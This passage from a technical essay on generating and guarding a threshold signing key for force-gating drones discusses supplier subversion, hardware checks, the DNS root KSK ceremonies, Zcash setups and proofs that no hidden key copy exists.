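A separate Estonian case is closer to the trusted dealer problem. The security rules for the ID cards required each chip to generate its own private key. Parsovs (2020), in *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, showed that the manufacturer had generated some keys outside the chip and had put the same key into different people's cards. Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional* reports that more than 70,000 cards had keys generated outside the chip, and that the manufacturer denied wrongdoing.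 Parsovs discovered the problem from the public certificates. Cardholders could not detect it from a working card, and custodians who receive devices with keys already inside are in the same position.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to some 120 countries. TRT World's *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm* reports that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines so that the agencies could read customers' messages. According to an investigation reprinted in the Daily Herald, the CIA and the NSA helped choose the staff, design the technology and sabotage the algorithms. The investigation quotes a CIA history as saying that at least two foreign countries, and possibly five or six, could read the messages.

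Buyers trusted Crypto AG partly because Switzerland was neutral. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 who owned the company and used that knowledge to decrypt foreign communications, but did not tell the responsible minister. A supplier's nationality is therefore weak evidence of who controls it, and even a minister in its home country may not know.

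Buying from a national supplier instead would protect the drone key from foreign agencies but expose it to the government that the key is meant to restrain. If the interior ministry can order a domestic manufacturer to subvert its devices, five domestic devices may give the ministry the whole key. A foreign supplier's devices may give it to another state. Neither supplier should equip enough custodians to form a quorum.

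### Checks on random numbers and software

The simplest protection is for each custodian to add numbers from several sources, such as its device and a set of dice. As with the custodians' contributions to the joint key, one unpredictable source is enough, provided that the other sources' numbers don't depend on its number. This protects the key from a bad source but doesn't reveal which source was bad.

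A die gives about 2.6 bits of randomness per roll, so 100 rolls are enough for a full 256-bit secret number. Coins also work but take 256 tosses. Even if the die's most frequent face came up a quarter of the time, 100 rolls would still give at least 200 bits, far too many to guess. The custodian should enter all the rolls and let the software hash them, which removes the visible bias.

The custodian can also use dice to check the device. If the software computes every message from the rolls by a published calculation, with no random choices of its own, each set of rolls has only one correct result. The custodian can enter 20 sets, record all the results, and only then pick one set at random to use. A second machine from another maker recomputes the other 19. This check always catches a device that ignores the dice every time, while one that gives a wrong result for a single set goes undetected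 only if the custodian picks that set, a chance of 1 in 20. The check can't detect whether the device stores the rolls and later transmits them by radio or reveals them to a repair technician.

Schnorr signatures need fresh random numbers for every order, so a device that worked correctly when the custodians generated the key can still leak its share years later.

Reproducible builds let the custodians' experts check the software, because anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same file. If the experts each compile the code and get the file the supplier delivered, the supplier didn't secretly add anything while compiling. The comparison won't find a flaw already in the source code or a trapdoor in the chip, and a compiler that all the experts share could add the same malicious code to every copy. The experts also need evidence that the device runs that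 file, which attestation is meant to provide. Outsiders couldn't have done this check on the chips affected by ROCA, because they had no source code and couldn't extract the library from the chip.

### Destroying devices for inspection

Custodians can buy more devices than they need, pick some at random to use and have a laboratory take the rest apart. The supplier must deliver all the devices before anyone makes the choice. Suppose the five custodians of the drone key buy 20 devices from one supplier, use five and destroy 15. To get the key without being detected, the supplier must have subverted at least three of the devices in use and none of the others. Its best plan is to subvert exactly three, and the chance that all three end up in use is 10/1,140, or about 0.9 per cent. If the custodians buy only ten devices and destroy five, the chance is 10/120, or about 8 per cent.

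These figures assume that the laboratory recognises every subverted device, which is optimistic. In *A Touch of Evil*, Mavroudis, Cerulli and colleagues (2017) describe published hardware trojans that need only a single logic gate, and judge that attackers seem to have the advantage over those trying to detect such changes. A laboratory that misses a change in one device will probably miss the same change in all 15. Random destruction therefore works best against crude changes, such as an added radio or a replaced chip, and against tampering with a few devices during delivery.

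### How many suppliers a group needs

Joint generation limits the damage when these checks fail. In the 3-of-5 drone key, one subverted device exposes only one share. But three devices from the same subverted supplier expose the key, even if the five custodians are otherwise independent.

No supplier should therefore equip more than two of the five, so the group needs at least three suppliers. Suppose that each supplier is subverted with a probability of 10 per cent, independently of the others, and that whoever subverts them pools the results:

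| Devices from each supplier | Chance that the key is exposed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10% |
| 3 and 2 | 10% |
| 2, 2 and 1 | 2.8% |
| 2, 1, 1 and 1 | 2.8% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 0.9% |

Adding a second supplier achieves nothing here, because one of the two must equip at least three custodians. The last three arrangements are safe if the attackers don't cooperate, since no attacker has more than two shares. But intelligence services do cooperate, as the Crypto AG case shows. The 10 per cent figure is invented.

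Devices from different brands can share a faulty component. The ROCA vulnerability affected computers from Lenovo, HP, Toshiba and Fujitsu because all of them used Infineon's chips. Five custodians who had each bought a different brand could have ended up with the same faulty library. Custodians need to ask who made each device's chip, who wrote its cryptographic library and who supplied its random number generator.

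### Building for subverted devices

Each custodian can also divide its share among several chips. Mavroudis and colleagues built a device called Myst from 120 smartcard chips, arranged in groups of three from different manufacturers. Each group generates a key jointly, and all three chips must take part in using it, so the key stays secret as long as one of them is honest. Generating a key jointly took 303 milliseconds longer than generating one on a single chip, and decryption took less than 1 per cent longer.

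If all five custodians of the drone key used such groups, with the same three manufacturers, an attacker would have to subvert all three manufacturers to learn even one share. If each manufacturer has a 10 per cent chance of being subverted, the chance of that is 0.1 per cent, compared with 0.9 per cent for five single devices from five suppliers. However, any one manufacturer could disable its chips and stop every custodian from signing. Software is another shared weakness, because Myst's chips all have to run correct code. The extra time and chips are acceptable for a force-gating key, but Myst is a research prototype for elliptic-curve keys, and a version for ML-DSA would need the much harder joint protocols that lattice keys require.

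In 2015, Ilya Mironov and Noah Stephens-Davidowitz introduced another defence, the cryptographic reverse firewall, which is a second machine placed between the custodian's device and the network. It adds its own randomness to every message to stop the device from leaking secrets. Suppose custodian 1's device broadcasts 8, which is 2³, and the firewall picks the random number 4. The firewall multiplies 8 by 2⁴ to get 13, modulo 23, and adds 4 to the piece for custodian 2, which changes it from 7 to 0, modulo 11. The piece still passes Feldman's check, because 13 × 4² and 2⁰ are both 1 modulo 23. Custodian 1's contribution changes from 3 to 7, which the device's maker can't predict. A full firewall would change the slope in the same way, which would erase any message hidden in the device's choices. The firewall never has access to the device's secrets, so an attacker has to subvert both machines.

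Reverse firewalls are not yet practical for most joint key generation because they conflict with other protections. ChillDKG, for example, requires a proof that custodian 1 knows its contribution. The device's proof matches the original 8, not the firewall's 13, and the firewall can't make a new proof because it doesn't know the secret 3. Designers would have to build the protocol around the firewall from the start, and neither ChillDKG nor the FROST specification does so. Some Bitcoin hardware wallets already use a simpler, related method. The computer connected to the wallet contributes to the random number behind each signature, then checks that the wallet used the contribution. Until a standard for shared keys includes something similar, custodians can get most of the benefit from dice, chips from several manufacturers and software that anyone can rebuild.

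## Generating a key in front of witnesses

Some groups can't generate their key jointly, perhaps because their machine accepts only RSA signatures or because nobody sells equipment for the protocol they need. They can instead hold a key ceremony, in which a device generates the key in front of witnesses. The device takes the dealer's place, so it matters what it does and how much of that the witnesses can see.

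### Hardware security modules

A hardware security module (HSM) is a small computer in a tamper-resistant case. It generates a private key, stores it and signs with it, so the key never has to appear on an ordinary computer. VeriSign's *Root Zone Signing Proposal* (2008) describes an HSM model that kept its key on a removable token about the size of a cassette tape. The key could leave the token only to be copied, in encrypted form, to a second token.

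Owners need that exception because they would otherwise lose the key if the device broke. But it also lets anyone who can enrol a second device copy the key.

Many HSMs work only after several people approve. The owners of VeriSign's model could link up to 16 plastic keys to a token and choose how many had to be present before it would sign. The plastic keys contained only serial numbers, so with the small key from the earlier examples, the token would hold the 6 and the plastic keys would only authorize its use. Someone who broke into the token would therefore get the 6 without any plastic keys. Shamir's scheme has no such place to break into, because each custodian has only a share.

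### The key at the top of the domain name system

The best-documented key ceremonies protect the domain name system (DNS), which turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of computers. At the top of the system is a short list called the root zone, which since 2010 has carried digital signatures that let software detect forged answers. Its most important key is the key signing key (KSK), which signs the keys that the company Verisign uses to sign the zone. Millions of machines have the KSK's public key installed and trust whatever the KSK signs, much as a drone would trust the public key of a signing gate.

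The non-profit ICANN is responsible for the KSK, and staff of its IANA department look after it at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. They usually hold four ceremonies a year. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) lists the attendees as staff of ICANN and Verisign, volunteers from the internet community, external auditors and occasional guests.

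Each site has seven volunteer Crypto Officers, and at least three of them must take part before an HSM will use the key. Another seven volunteers hold shares that protect the backups, and restoring a backup requires five of those shares. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) bars anyone affiliated with ICANN, Verisign or the ICANN subsidiary that runs the ceremonies from either role. It also requires each volunteer who holds a share to prove once a year that they still have it.

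Filip (2023), in *Root Zone KSK ceremony*, describes the layout from a Crypto Officer's point of view. The ceremony room is the fourth of seven security tiers. Beyond it are a safe room, then separate safes for equipment and credentials, then the deposit boxes inside the credential safe. Each Crypto Officer has the key to a deposit box, where the credentials stay between ceremonies.

### Generating KSK-2024

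IANA generated the current key, KSK-2024, in Culpeper on 26 April 2024. The work had begun on 27 March, when staff tested the new HSMs in front of three cameras. On 25 April, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 1* (2024), they replaced two of the seven recovery share holders and reissued that group's credentials.

IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 2* (2024) gives the timetable and records for the day. Participants checked in from 9 a.m. and the ceremony began at 10. The timetable allowed 5 hours and 40 minutes of work, with two breaks, and IANA kept the next day free in case something went wrong. IANA planned for all seven of Culpeper's Crypto Officers and all seven recovery share holders to attend in person, so that staff could make every set of credentials on the spot.

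A ceremony follows a script that IANA writes. The participants take equipment and credentials out of the safes and compare the numbers on the tamper-evident bags with those recorded at the previous ceremony. They check that their copy of the published operating system matches its published hash, then use it to start a laptop that has no hard disk. The Crypto Officers then insert their credentials one at a time to activate the HSM. Someone records the time of each step on a printed script and notes every departure from it.

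For this ceremony, staff first had to set up two new HSMs, 9E and 10E. The log of the key's generation is stamped 17:30:35 UTC, three and a half hours after the ceremony began. An HSM generated a 2,048-bit RSA key pair, and staff copied the private key in encrypted form to four backup HSMs, two for each site. The policy requires staff to seal the backups in signed and numbered bags before anyone removes them.

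Filip reports that the ceremony that generated the previous key, in April 2023, took 19 people three and a half hours and had a 44-page script. A ceremony in May 2022 took 14 people six hours. It generated no key, but replaced two volunteers and destroyed an HSM.

In *Root DNSSEC KSK Ceremony 53-1 & 53-2 Materials*, Foley (2024) announced on 7 May that the ceremony records were online. They include the script as planned and as annotated, footage from three cameras, the laptop's operating system and the logs. Anyone can compare the two scripts to see where the ceremony departed from the plan.

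The two backups for El Segundo then had to cross the country. The policy allows only IANA's trusted staff to carry them. If anyone loses track of a device on the way, IANA must treat the key as compromised and never use it. IANA also can't use the key until every backup is in its safe. It loaded KSK-2024 into the HSMs at El Segundo on 17 July, 82 days after generating it.

### What the witnesses could check

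A careful witness at such a ceremony can confirm a good deal, but each check stops at the HSM's case:

| A witness can check that | A witness cannot see whether |
|---|---|
| The seals and bag numbers match the last record | Someone altered the device before it was first sealed |
| The laptop runs the published software | The HSM runs the software its maker describes |
| Three Crypto Officers inserted credentials | The HSM would also work without them |
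| The log shows the same public key that IANA later publishes | The private key was new, or somebody already knew it |
| Staff connected only the listed backup devices | The HSM also stored the key somewhere else |

The witnesses guard against the people in the room, and everyone still has to trust the manufacturer, whose devices may be subverted.

IANA's policy also creates a weakness outside the device, because it requires each site to store everything needed to activate its HSMs. The policy prints the PIN for every card, 11223344, so the PIN protects nothing. Anyone who could open the safes and deposit boxes at one site unobserved could activate its HSMs without a Crypto Officer. In February 2020 a locksmith had to drill open a jammed safe at El Segundo before a ceremony could go ahead. In April that year, when the pandemic had stopped travel, Crypto Officers mailed their deposit-box keys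 to ICANN's staff, who opened the boxes while the officers watched by video.

ICANN did all of this openly and to keep the internet working. But the episodes show that the Crypto Officers' control depends on locks in ICANN's building and on ICANN's willingness to respect them. A prime minister whose guards surrounded a similar building could have the boxes drilled in one night. The custodians of the drone key should therefore take their shares home.

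NLnet Labs' *Supporting DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* advises organisers to plan for a missed quorum, citing ICANN's experience in the pandemic. IANA's remedy is to generate signatures further in advance than usual and store them securely. That is reasonable for a list of internet addresses, but anyone who held a stock of signed drone orders could command the drones without a quorum.

### Counting the authorised copies

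A ceremony of this kind deliberately produces several complete copies of the key. KSK-2024 probably exists in ten devices:

| Devices | Place | What protects the key |
|---|---|---|
| HSMs 9E and 10E | Culpeper | Tamper-resistant case, safe, credentials of three Crypto Officers |
| Two HSMs added in July 2024 | El Segundo | The same |
| Backups 1E and 2E | Culpeper | Sealed bag and safe; restoring one takes Crypto Officers' credentials and five of seven recovery shares |
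| Backups 1W and 2W | El Segundo | The same |
| Backups 3E and 3W, added in November 2025 and February 2026 | One at each site | The same |

The total assumes that El Segundo has two working HSMs, as Culpeper does, and that IANA loaded the key onto the two newest backups. *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists those backups but not their contents. An inspector would need to settle both points, because nobody can recognise an unauthorised copy without an exact list of the authorised ones.

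The number of groups of officers whose credentials are sufficient also matters. ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) explains that the new HSMs, made by Thales, use identical sets of credentials at both sites, whereas the old ones used a different set at each. Previously, three officers from the same site had to cooperate, which allowed 70 possible trios among the 14 officers. Now any three officers with different credentials are enough, even if they belong to different sites, which allows 280. ICANN accepts the change because the credentials stay in deposit boxes, and each officer has the key to a box at only one site. Security therefore depends more on the boxes than it did before.

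Copying the key to another device requires what Thales calls the domain key, which all the HSMs and backups must share. According to *Thales Luna Credentials questions*, an exchange on an ICANN mailing list, staff using the old HSMs sometimes put a temporary copy of the equivalent key on new cards, then wiped and destroyed the cards. The policy still provides for temporary shares and requires several people to carry them, so that no single courier has enough to rebuild the key.

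The new HSMs also have a lower security rating than the old ones. According to ICANN, the main difference is that a device with the highest rating detects intrusion even when switched off, and erases its keys if someone opens it. This requires a battery, which can fail. ICANN argues that it would respond to a break-in the same way with either device. That is convincing if ICANN notices the break-in, but the custodians of a key that gates force have to worry about break-ins that nobody notices. They should prefer the higher rating and plan for battery failures.

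### The key that IANA never used

In April 2023, IANA generated KSK-2023 to replace the existing root zone key, and it copied the new key to its second site that July. But also in April, it learned that the manufacturer of its Keyper HSMs was ending production and would offer no successor. A Keyper could not export its keys to another company's device, so KSK-2023 would have outlived support for the hardware that held it, as Wessels and Arends (2026) explain in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*. IANA abandoned KSK-2023, switched to Thales HSMs and generated KSK-2024 instead.

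The restriction that stopped people from copying the key also stopped IANA from moving it. If a public key were wired into chips, like the one in Petrie's off-switch, its owners could not switch to a new key when the HSM holding the private key went out of production. They would have to keep the old HSMs running for as long as the chips were in use, or start with an HSM that allows the key to be exported and accept the risk that someone uses this to make a copy.

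ICANN planned to destroy KSK-2023 only in 2027, so copies of a key that was never used will have sat in safes for about four years. The copies do little harm because no resolver trusts the key. An abandoned key that gates automated force would be more dangerous if a manufacturer had already loaded its public key into some machines.

Signing with KSK-2024 began on schedule on 11 October 2026, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). Four days later, ICANN announced that the switch had gone as planned, though it was looking into reports that some systems had been affected. IANA will revoke the previous key on 11 January 2027. It plans to generate the next key, KSK-2027, and introduce six new HSMs on 30 April 2027. A move from RSA to a newer signature algorithm is planned to begin that year.

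Revoking a key doesn't remove it from every machine. Wessels and Arends found that about 3.5 per cent of the resolvers that report which keys they trust still had the original KSK from 2010, which IANA revoked in 2019. A hidden copy of a retired drone key would likewise work on any drone that had missed the revocation.

### The "M of N" option of 2008

The US government once considered a shared key for the DNS root zone. In 2008 the root zone was still unsigned, and ICANN and Verisign had submitted rival plans for signing it. NTIA, the US Department of Commerce agency that then oversaw the root zone, put six models out for comment in *Enhancing the Security and Stability of the Internet's Domain Name* (2008).

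In the sixth model, called "M of N", several organisations would jointly generate the KSK, and each would keep a share of the private key. Any M of them together could sign. This resembles distributed key generation, and NTIA cited a 1998 paper on shared RSA keys by Tal Rabin, who also co-wrote the repaired protocol of Gennaro and colleagues. NTIA left M and N open and warned that more participants would make the key more complex to manage.

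NTIA doesn't seem to have settled how the shares would work. Its diagram, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, shows the organisations using their shares to "reconstitute" the key. If they had done that for each signature, the computer that combined the shares would have held the whole key.

VeriSign used the same term for something weaker. It proposed that the twelve organisations running the root servers, three of them based outside the United States, should control the KSK. But they would have held the plastic keys described earlier, while the HSM with the complete private key stayed in VeriSign's building. VeriSign said that keeping the HSM would give it no special control over the key, which was true only if the HSM worked and the staff acted as promised.

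ICANN preferred a single custodian under observation. *DNSSEC @ IANA* (Lamb, 2008) proposed new hardware security modules for each new key and a ceremony that was filmed, broadcast and open to any interested party. Lamb argued that a key-signing key has no value until people agree to trust it, so they should see how it is made. The plan allowed for "M of N" equipment to be added later.

David Conrad, then at ICANN, wrote in *NTIA NoI* (as drc) that the KSK would be generated only once in several years, so every participant could be required to attend. A threshold would let the group create the key over a member's objection, but Conrad didn't see why that was worth the complexity. This is a good argument when the key is being generated, and ChillDKG requires everyone to take part for much the same reason. It is weaker when the key is being used, which happens four times a year and has to go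 ahead even if someone is ill.

Others mainly wanted a decision. CircleID's *Proposal for Signing the DNSSEC Root* (2008) says a group of specialists urged NTIA to start soon and to let one of the organisations already trusted with the root zone sign it. Koch's *Call for Support* (2008) says RIPE, the European network operators' group, asked that changing the organisations involved should not necessarily require new keys. A shared key could have met that request too, but only with further cryptography.

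The system that started in 2010 borrowed from both plans. ICANN keeps the KSK, Verisign signs the zone, and the volunteers' credentials work much like VeriSign's plastic keys. The reasons for dropping joint generation have to be inferred from the debate. Complexity and urgency clearly mattered, but the deciding factors were probably that the KSK is an RSA key, the hardest of the older types to generate jointly, and that HSMs with a built-in quorum were already on sale.

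The choice looks right for the DNS. Someone who stole the KSK would still have to deliver forged answers to victims, researchers would have a fair chance of noticing, and ICANN could replace the key. Someone who stole a drone key could do their damage within an hour.

### Ceremonies that need only one honest participant

Some cryptocurrencies hold ceremonies with much stronger protection against a hidden copy. The Zcash network lets people hide the amount of a payment while proving that they have the money to make it. The proofs rely on public numbers calculated from a secret. Anyone who knew the secret could create money undetected, so the designers wanted nobody ever to know it.

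The participants take turns. Using powers of 2 modulo 23 again, suppose the record starts with two numbers, both 2. Each participant picks a secret, raises the first number to the power of that secret and the second to the power of its square, and passes on the results:

| Participant | Secret | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 16 | 9 |
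| 3 | 7 | 18 | 8 |

The combined secret is 3 × 5 × 7 = 105, or 6 modulo 11. The final numbers are therefore 2⁶ = 18 and 2³⁶ = 2³ = 8, but nobody has calculated the secret 6. Each participant also publishes a proof that the new numbers follow from the previous ones, so anyone can check the whole chain afterwards. Real ceremonies do the same with thousands or millions of powers.

The participants then destroy their secrets. The 6 stays secret as long as one participant is honest. For example, if participant 2 really destroys the 5, the others can't recover the 6 by pooling the 3 and the 7 unless they can solve the discrete logarithm problem.

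Zcash held its first ceremony in October 2016 with six participants, who all had to stay involved until the end. One of them, who used the name John Dobbertin, turned out in 2022 to be Edward Snowden. For an upgrade in 2018, Zcash used a new protocol that let people contribute in turn and then leave. Its first stage had 87 participants and its second about 90. Ethereum's KZG ceremony, named after a method for checking large amounts of data, ran from January to August 2023 and collected 141,416 contributions, mostly through web browsers. Fewer people than that probably took part, since one person could contribute from several accounts.

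The 2016 ceremony also had a flaw that no participant could have prevented. In 2018 a cryptographer working for the Zcash company discovered that an error in the research paper behind the procedure had caused it to publish unnecessary numbers. Anyone who understood the error could use those numbers to forge proofs, even if all six participants had destroyed their secrets. The company took the ceremony's record offline so that nobody would find the flaw before it was fixed, and disclosed the flaw in February 2019. Witnesses who check each step against a script can't tell whether the script is right, so independent cryptographers have to review it beforehand.

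### Why a force-gating key is different

Participants in the Zcash and Ethereum ceremonies could destroy their secrets because nobody would need them again. The custodians of a force-gating key have to keep their shares, because the key must still work after the ceremony. Fewer than k custodians can therefore be allowed to be corrupt at any time in the life of the key, not just on the day it is generated.

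Suppose that each of five people has a 10 per cent chance of being dishonest, independently of the others. The chance that all five participants in a Zcash-style ceremony would keep their secrets instead of destroying them is 0.001 per cent, while the chance that at least three custodians of the 3 of 5 drone key would be dishonest is about 0.9 per cent. Adding participants reduces the ceremony's risk further, but if the drone key had nine custodians and still needed only three, its risk would rise to about 5 per cent.

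A 5-of-5 drone key would also be safe as long as one custodian was honest. But a single lost share would disable every drone, and any custodian could block every order.

Part of the idea carries over to distributed key generation, where people other than the custodians can also contribute, as in Chainlink's protocol. A hundred citizens could each pick a random line, encrypt its points for the five custodians and then destroy it. As with the custodians' own lines, one unpredictable line and one real deletion would be enough. But this would not stop three custodians from later combining their shares.

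### Joint generation in front of witnesses

A ceremony and a joint protocol cover different risks. The protocol ensures that no device ever holds the whole key, and the witnesses can confirm that five separate custodians, with five separate devices, actually ran it. For the 3 of 5 drone key, a combined procedure could go like this:

1. **Agree on the script.** The custodians settle the members, the threshold, the type of signature, the protocol and who may halt the ceremony. Outside cryptographers review the script.

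2. **Choose the place.** Meeting in one room makes the custodians' connections harder to cut, but it puts all five devices within reach of whoever controls the building, so the supreme court is a better host than the interior ministry. If the custodians can't agree on a host, each can stay at home with witnesses from the other four.

3. **Bring the devices.** Each custodian brings a sealed device that it has bought itself, with no more than two of the five from the same supplier. Witnesses record the seals and choose at random which spares go to a laboratory. The devices can be HSMs if they can run the protocol, but few can. An ordinary computer without a disk or radio is easier to inspect, though it gives a thief less trouble.

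4. **Check the software and identities.** Each custodian's expert computes the hash of the software and reads it aloud. The custodians then compare their long-term public keys in pairs.

5. **Add randomness.** Each custodian rolls dice behind a screen and types in the results. The cameras should show who goes behind the screen and what they carry, but never the dice or the keyboard.

6. **Run the protocol.** All messages pass through one visible cable hub, and each custodian keeps its own recording of them. If a device fails, the group notes the failure and starts again with new random numbers. It should reserve at least a second day, as IANA does.

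7. **Accept the key.** All five custodians sign the session record. Someone reads out the hash of the public key, and every witness leaves with a printed copy. The custodians then make the test signatures.

8. **Store the shares.** Each custodian takes its share away and may keep a backup of it in another building that it controls. Nobody makes a backup of the whole key. The list of authorised copies therefore contains only shares, at most ten of them if each custodian keeps one backup. Two backups in the same vault as a third custodian's share would make a quorum, so the group should agree on the locations.

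9. **Load the public key.** Witnesses compare the public key in a random sample of drones with their printed copies.

10. **Clear the equipment.** The custodians switch off the computers, remove any storage and destroy the parts that handled their random lines.

The group also has to decide what to publish. The script, software, commitments and signatures contain no secrets, but the full session record of a protocol such as ChillDKG includes the encrypted shares. The group can keep that record under seal and publish a hash of it, so an inspector can check years later that nobody has altered the record.

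The armed forces can't broadcast a key ceremony as IANA does, because footage could show an enemy which device to attack, how the building is guarded and whom to kidnap. But outsiders with security clearances, such as judges, auditors and opposition members of a parliamentary defence committee, can still attend as witnesses. These witnesses can release the footage after the officials have left their posts and the equipment is no longer in use.

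The clearances are then the weak point. If the interior ministry issues them, it can refuse a capable engineer from the audit office and approve one who will notice nothing. Each custodian should be able to choose its own witnesses from a pool of people cleared well in advance, and a court should hear appeals against clearance decisions. At least one witness for each custodian has to understand the protocol, because a judge who doesn't understand it can watch five people type without knowing whether they are following it.

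The group can also hold a public rehearsal in front of journalists and foreign experts, using the same script, software and device models to generate a key that no drone will ever accept. Outsiders can then study the procedure in detail and report mistakes before the closed ceremony. The cleared witnesses then only have to check whether the real ceremony followed the public script and record every deviation.

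## Judging a claim that no hidden copy exists

No auditor can honestly certify to a parliament or court that nobody has a hidden copy of the drone key, because someone who copied the key can behave exactly like someone who didn't. But an auditor can certify some narrower claims unconditionally, and others under a stated assumption about the suspect's equipment or accomplices.

### Why no test finds a slip of paper

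Suppose the technical office generated the key, 6, and the auditor can ask it anything, request test signatures, read every file on its computers and demand any cryptographic proof. An honest office answers by following some procedure with the information it has. A dishonest office can hide a slip of paper with the 6 on it in a bank vault, then follow the same procedure with the same information. The two offices are therefore equally likely to give any particular answer, whatever the auditor asks and however much computing power the auditor has.

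If honest offices pass a test 99 per cent of the time, dishonest ones do too, so an auditor who thought beforehand that there was a 20 per cent chance of a copy should still think so afterwards. Proofs of knowledge, such as those in PedPop, can't help either. They show that somebody knows a number, and the office can prove that it knows the number whether or not there is another copy in a vault.

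The argument assumes that the dishonest office can store the extra copy, get help unnoticed, control the machine that made the key and duplicate data at will. Researchers have tried to remove each of these abilities.

### Filling a device's memory

Perito and Tsudik's 2010 paper, *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, describes a check that leaves a device no spare storage for a hidden copy. If the device can hold exactly 644 kilobytes, the auditor has it store 644 kilobytes of random data and then send the data back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that returns all of it must have overwritten whatever it held before.

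Sending everything back is slow, so in a faster version the device returns only a short fingerprint of the data. An ordinary hash would be unsafe because the device could update it as the data arrived and discard the data, leaving its old contents untouched. The fingerprint therefore also depends on a secret number that the auditor sends last, so the device has to store all the data before it can begin the calculation. On a small wireless sensor, sending the data took about 59 seconds and computing the fastest fingerprint took another 28.

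It is hard to prove that a key has been erased because a key is so small. To save time, Perito and Tsudik suggest checking only 512 of the sensor's 5,120 memory blocks, chosen at random. They put the chance of catching a device that has kept 51 blocks of old code at 99.94 per cent, although their formula gives 99.4. But a 32-byte key fits into a single block, and the same check would find it only about one time in ten. Even the full check leaves between 200 and 274 bytes of working memory unchecked, depending on the version, enough for at least six keys. They suggest including the working memory in the fingerprint, and an auditor looking for a key would have to insist on this.

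The proof also needs a device with a known amount of memory, unmodified hardware and a short built-in program that nobody can alter. A laptop is a poor candidate because its solid-state drive has spare capacity that ordinary commands can't reach. The device must also have no outside help during the test, because an accomplice could store the random data and send the device the right fingerprint. Timing the replies can expose an accomplice who is far away.

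Even this isolation starts too late to rule out a hidden copy. If the device sent the 6 to an accomplice the day before, it can still erase its memory completely and pass the test. The device must have been cut off from the moment it first held the key, and nobody who could read the key can have taken a copy out of the room. After a key ceremony, destroying the equipment is simpler than proving erasure. A proof of erasure is more useful for equipment that its owner has to keep, such as a drone controller that has handled a data key.

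### Proving that one machine knows the secret

Dziembowski, Faust and Lizurej (2023) used an approach they call individual cryptography to remove a different ability, spreading a secret over several parties. Multiparty computation methods let a group calculate with a secret that no member holds in full. Such a group can pass an ordinary proof of knowledge, and so can an enclave that contains the secret and lets outsiders use it only in limited ways. Individual cryptography relies on tasks that are too slow to do by multiparty computation or through such an enclave, so anyone who finishes in time must have the whole secret on one machine.

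*On Security of Systems Built on Blockchains* (Lizurej, 2024) describes a way to prove that a single party holds a whole secret. The verifier sends a fresh random number and sets a short time limit. The prover has to find many numbers that, when hashed with the random number and the secret, give a result beginning with a certain number of zeros. With 20 binary zeros, finding each number takes about a million attempts on average. A chip built for Bitcoin mining can do this quickly enough, but a group that has to compute each hash jointly over the internet can't.

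Two people who each hold half of the secret might instead take turns, one hashing the first half and passing the results to the other. The protocol prevents this by going through the whole secret more times than they could exchange messages before the deadline. Lizurej considers 1,000 exchanges per second a reasonable limit.

The proof shows that at least one machine has the whole secret, whereas an auditor of a force-gating key wants to know that no hidden copy exists. It doesn't rule out other copies, so the technical office would pass it with the slip still in the vault. Lizurej explicitly sets aside copies on several devices that belong to one person. If the five custodians generated the drone key jointly, no machine should be able to pass. Only the owner of a hidden copy could, and that person has no reason to volunteer.

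A proof of this kind could still be useful for a single share. It could show that the supreme court holds its share on one machine, and has not split it among others or put it in an enclave that the interior ministry can use. In the basic protocol the verifier must also know the secret, which would be unacceptable for a share, but Lizurej outlines a version that keeps the secret hidden from the verifier.

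The methods are also new. Ciszewski, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Modeling Individual Knowledge*, demonstrated practical attacks on two related schemes by other researchers. Their designers had treated hashing as a single indivisible step, but real hash functions read a long input piece by piece. So one party can process the first half of a secret and pass a short intermediate result to a second party, who can then compute any number of hashes without seeing that half. Ciszewski and colleagues propose repairs and promise a full security analysis.

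Cost is another obstacle, since some designers suggested that honest provers use old Bitcoin-mining machines. *SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) requires the prover to compute the hashes one after another. A group would then have to exchange messages at each step, which is slow, so far fewer hashes are enough and an honest prover could use an ordinary computer.

The same idea can discourage custodians from pooling their shares in secret. *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme in which any quorum that rebuilds the secret illegally leaves at least one member with evidence against another. That member can take the evidence to a judge, and nobody can frame a custodian who didn't cheat. However, the scheme has a dealer, and it is meant for secrets that become public later, such as sealed bids, rather than for a key in regular use.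 It also depends on the conspirators being willing to betray one another. Dziembowski and colleagues say that security is impossible if one person controls a whole quorum, as a prime minister who controls three custodians of the drone key does.

### Keys that a device won't release

Attestation is the only one of these approaches in wide commercial use. The manufacturer installs a signing key in each device, and the device uses it to sign a statement that it generated a certain private key internally and will not export it. If the hardware works as described, the technical office never sees the private key and so cannot copy it. The signed statement is evidence against a hidden copy, but the auditor has to trust the device and its maker, as witnesses at an HSM ceremony do.

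Sehrawat (2026), in *UC-Secure Star DKG for Non-Exportable Key Shares with VSS-Free Enforcement*, combines such devices with joint generation. This is difficult because Pedersen's protocol requires custodians to send out pieces of their lines, and these devices do not release them. In Star DKG, each device instead issues a certificate from which anyone can calculate the public counterpart of the secret inside. The participants add proofs that the secrets in the different devices are consistent with each other, so no share has to leave its device in readable form.

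The "star" is the pattern of approvals, in which every signature needs one central party and any one of the others. Sehrawat designed it for digital wallets in which a company must co-sign every payment but can never make one alone. A state could put the supreme court at the centre, so that every drone order needed the court and one other custodian. The court could then veto any order, but would have to persuade only one other custodian to approve one. The scheme also can't produce a 3-of-5 key.

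Sehrawat's security proof assumes that the device releases nothing it shouldn't and that nobody can return it to an earlier state. Even if this holds, a share that can't be exported may still have copies. When a user adds recovery devices in Star DKG, those devices all receive the same share, which travels in encrypted form from one attested device to another. An auditor therefore needs a list of every device that has joined.

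### What the attacks of 2025 showed

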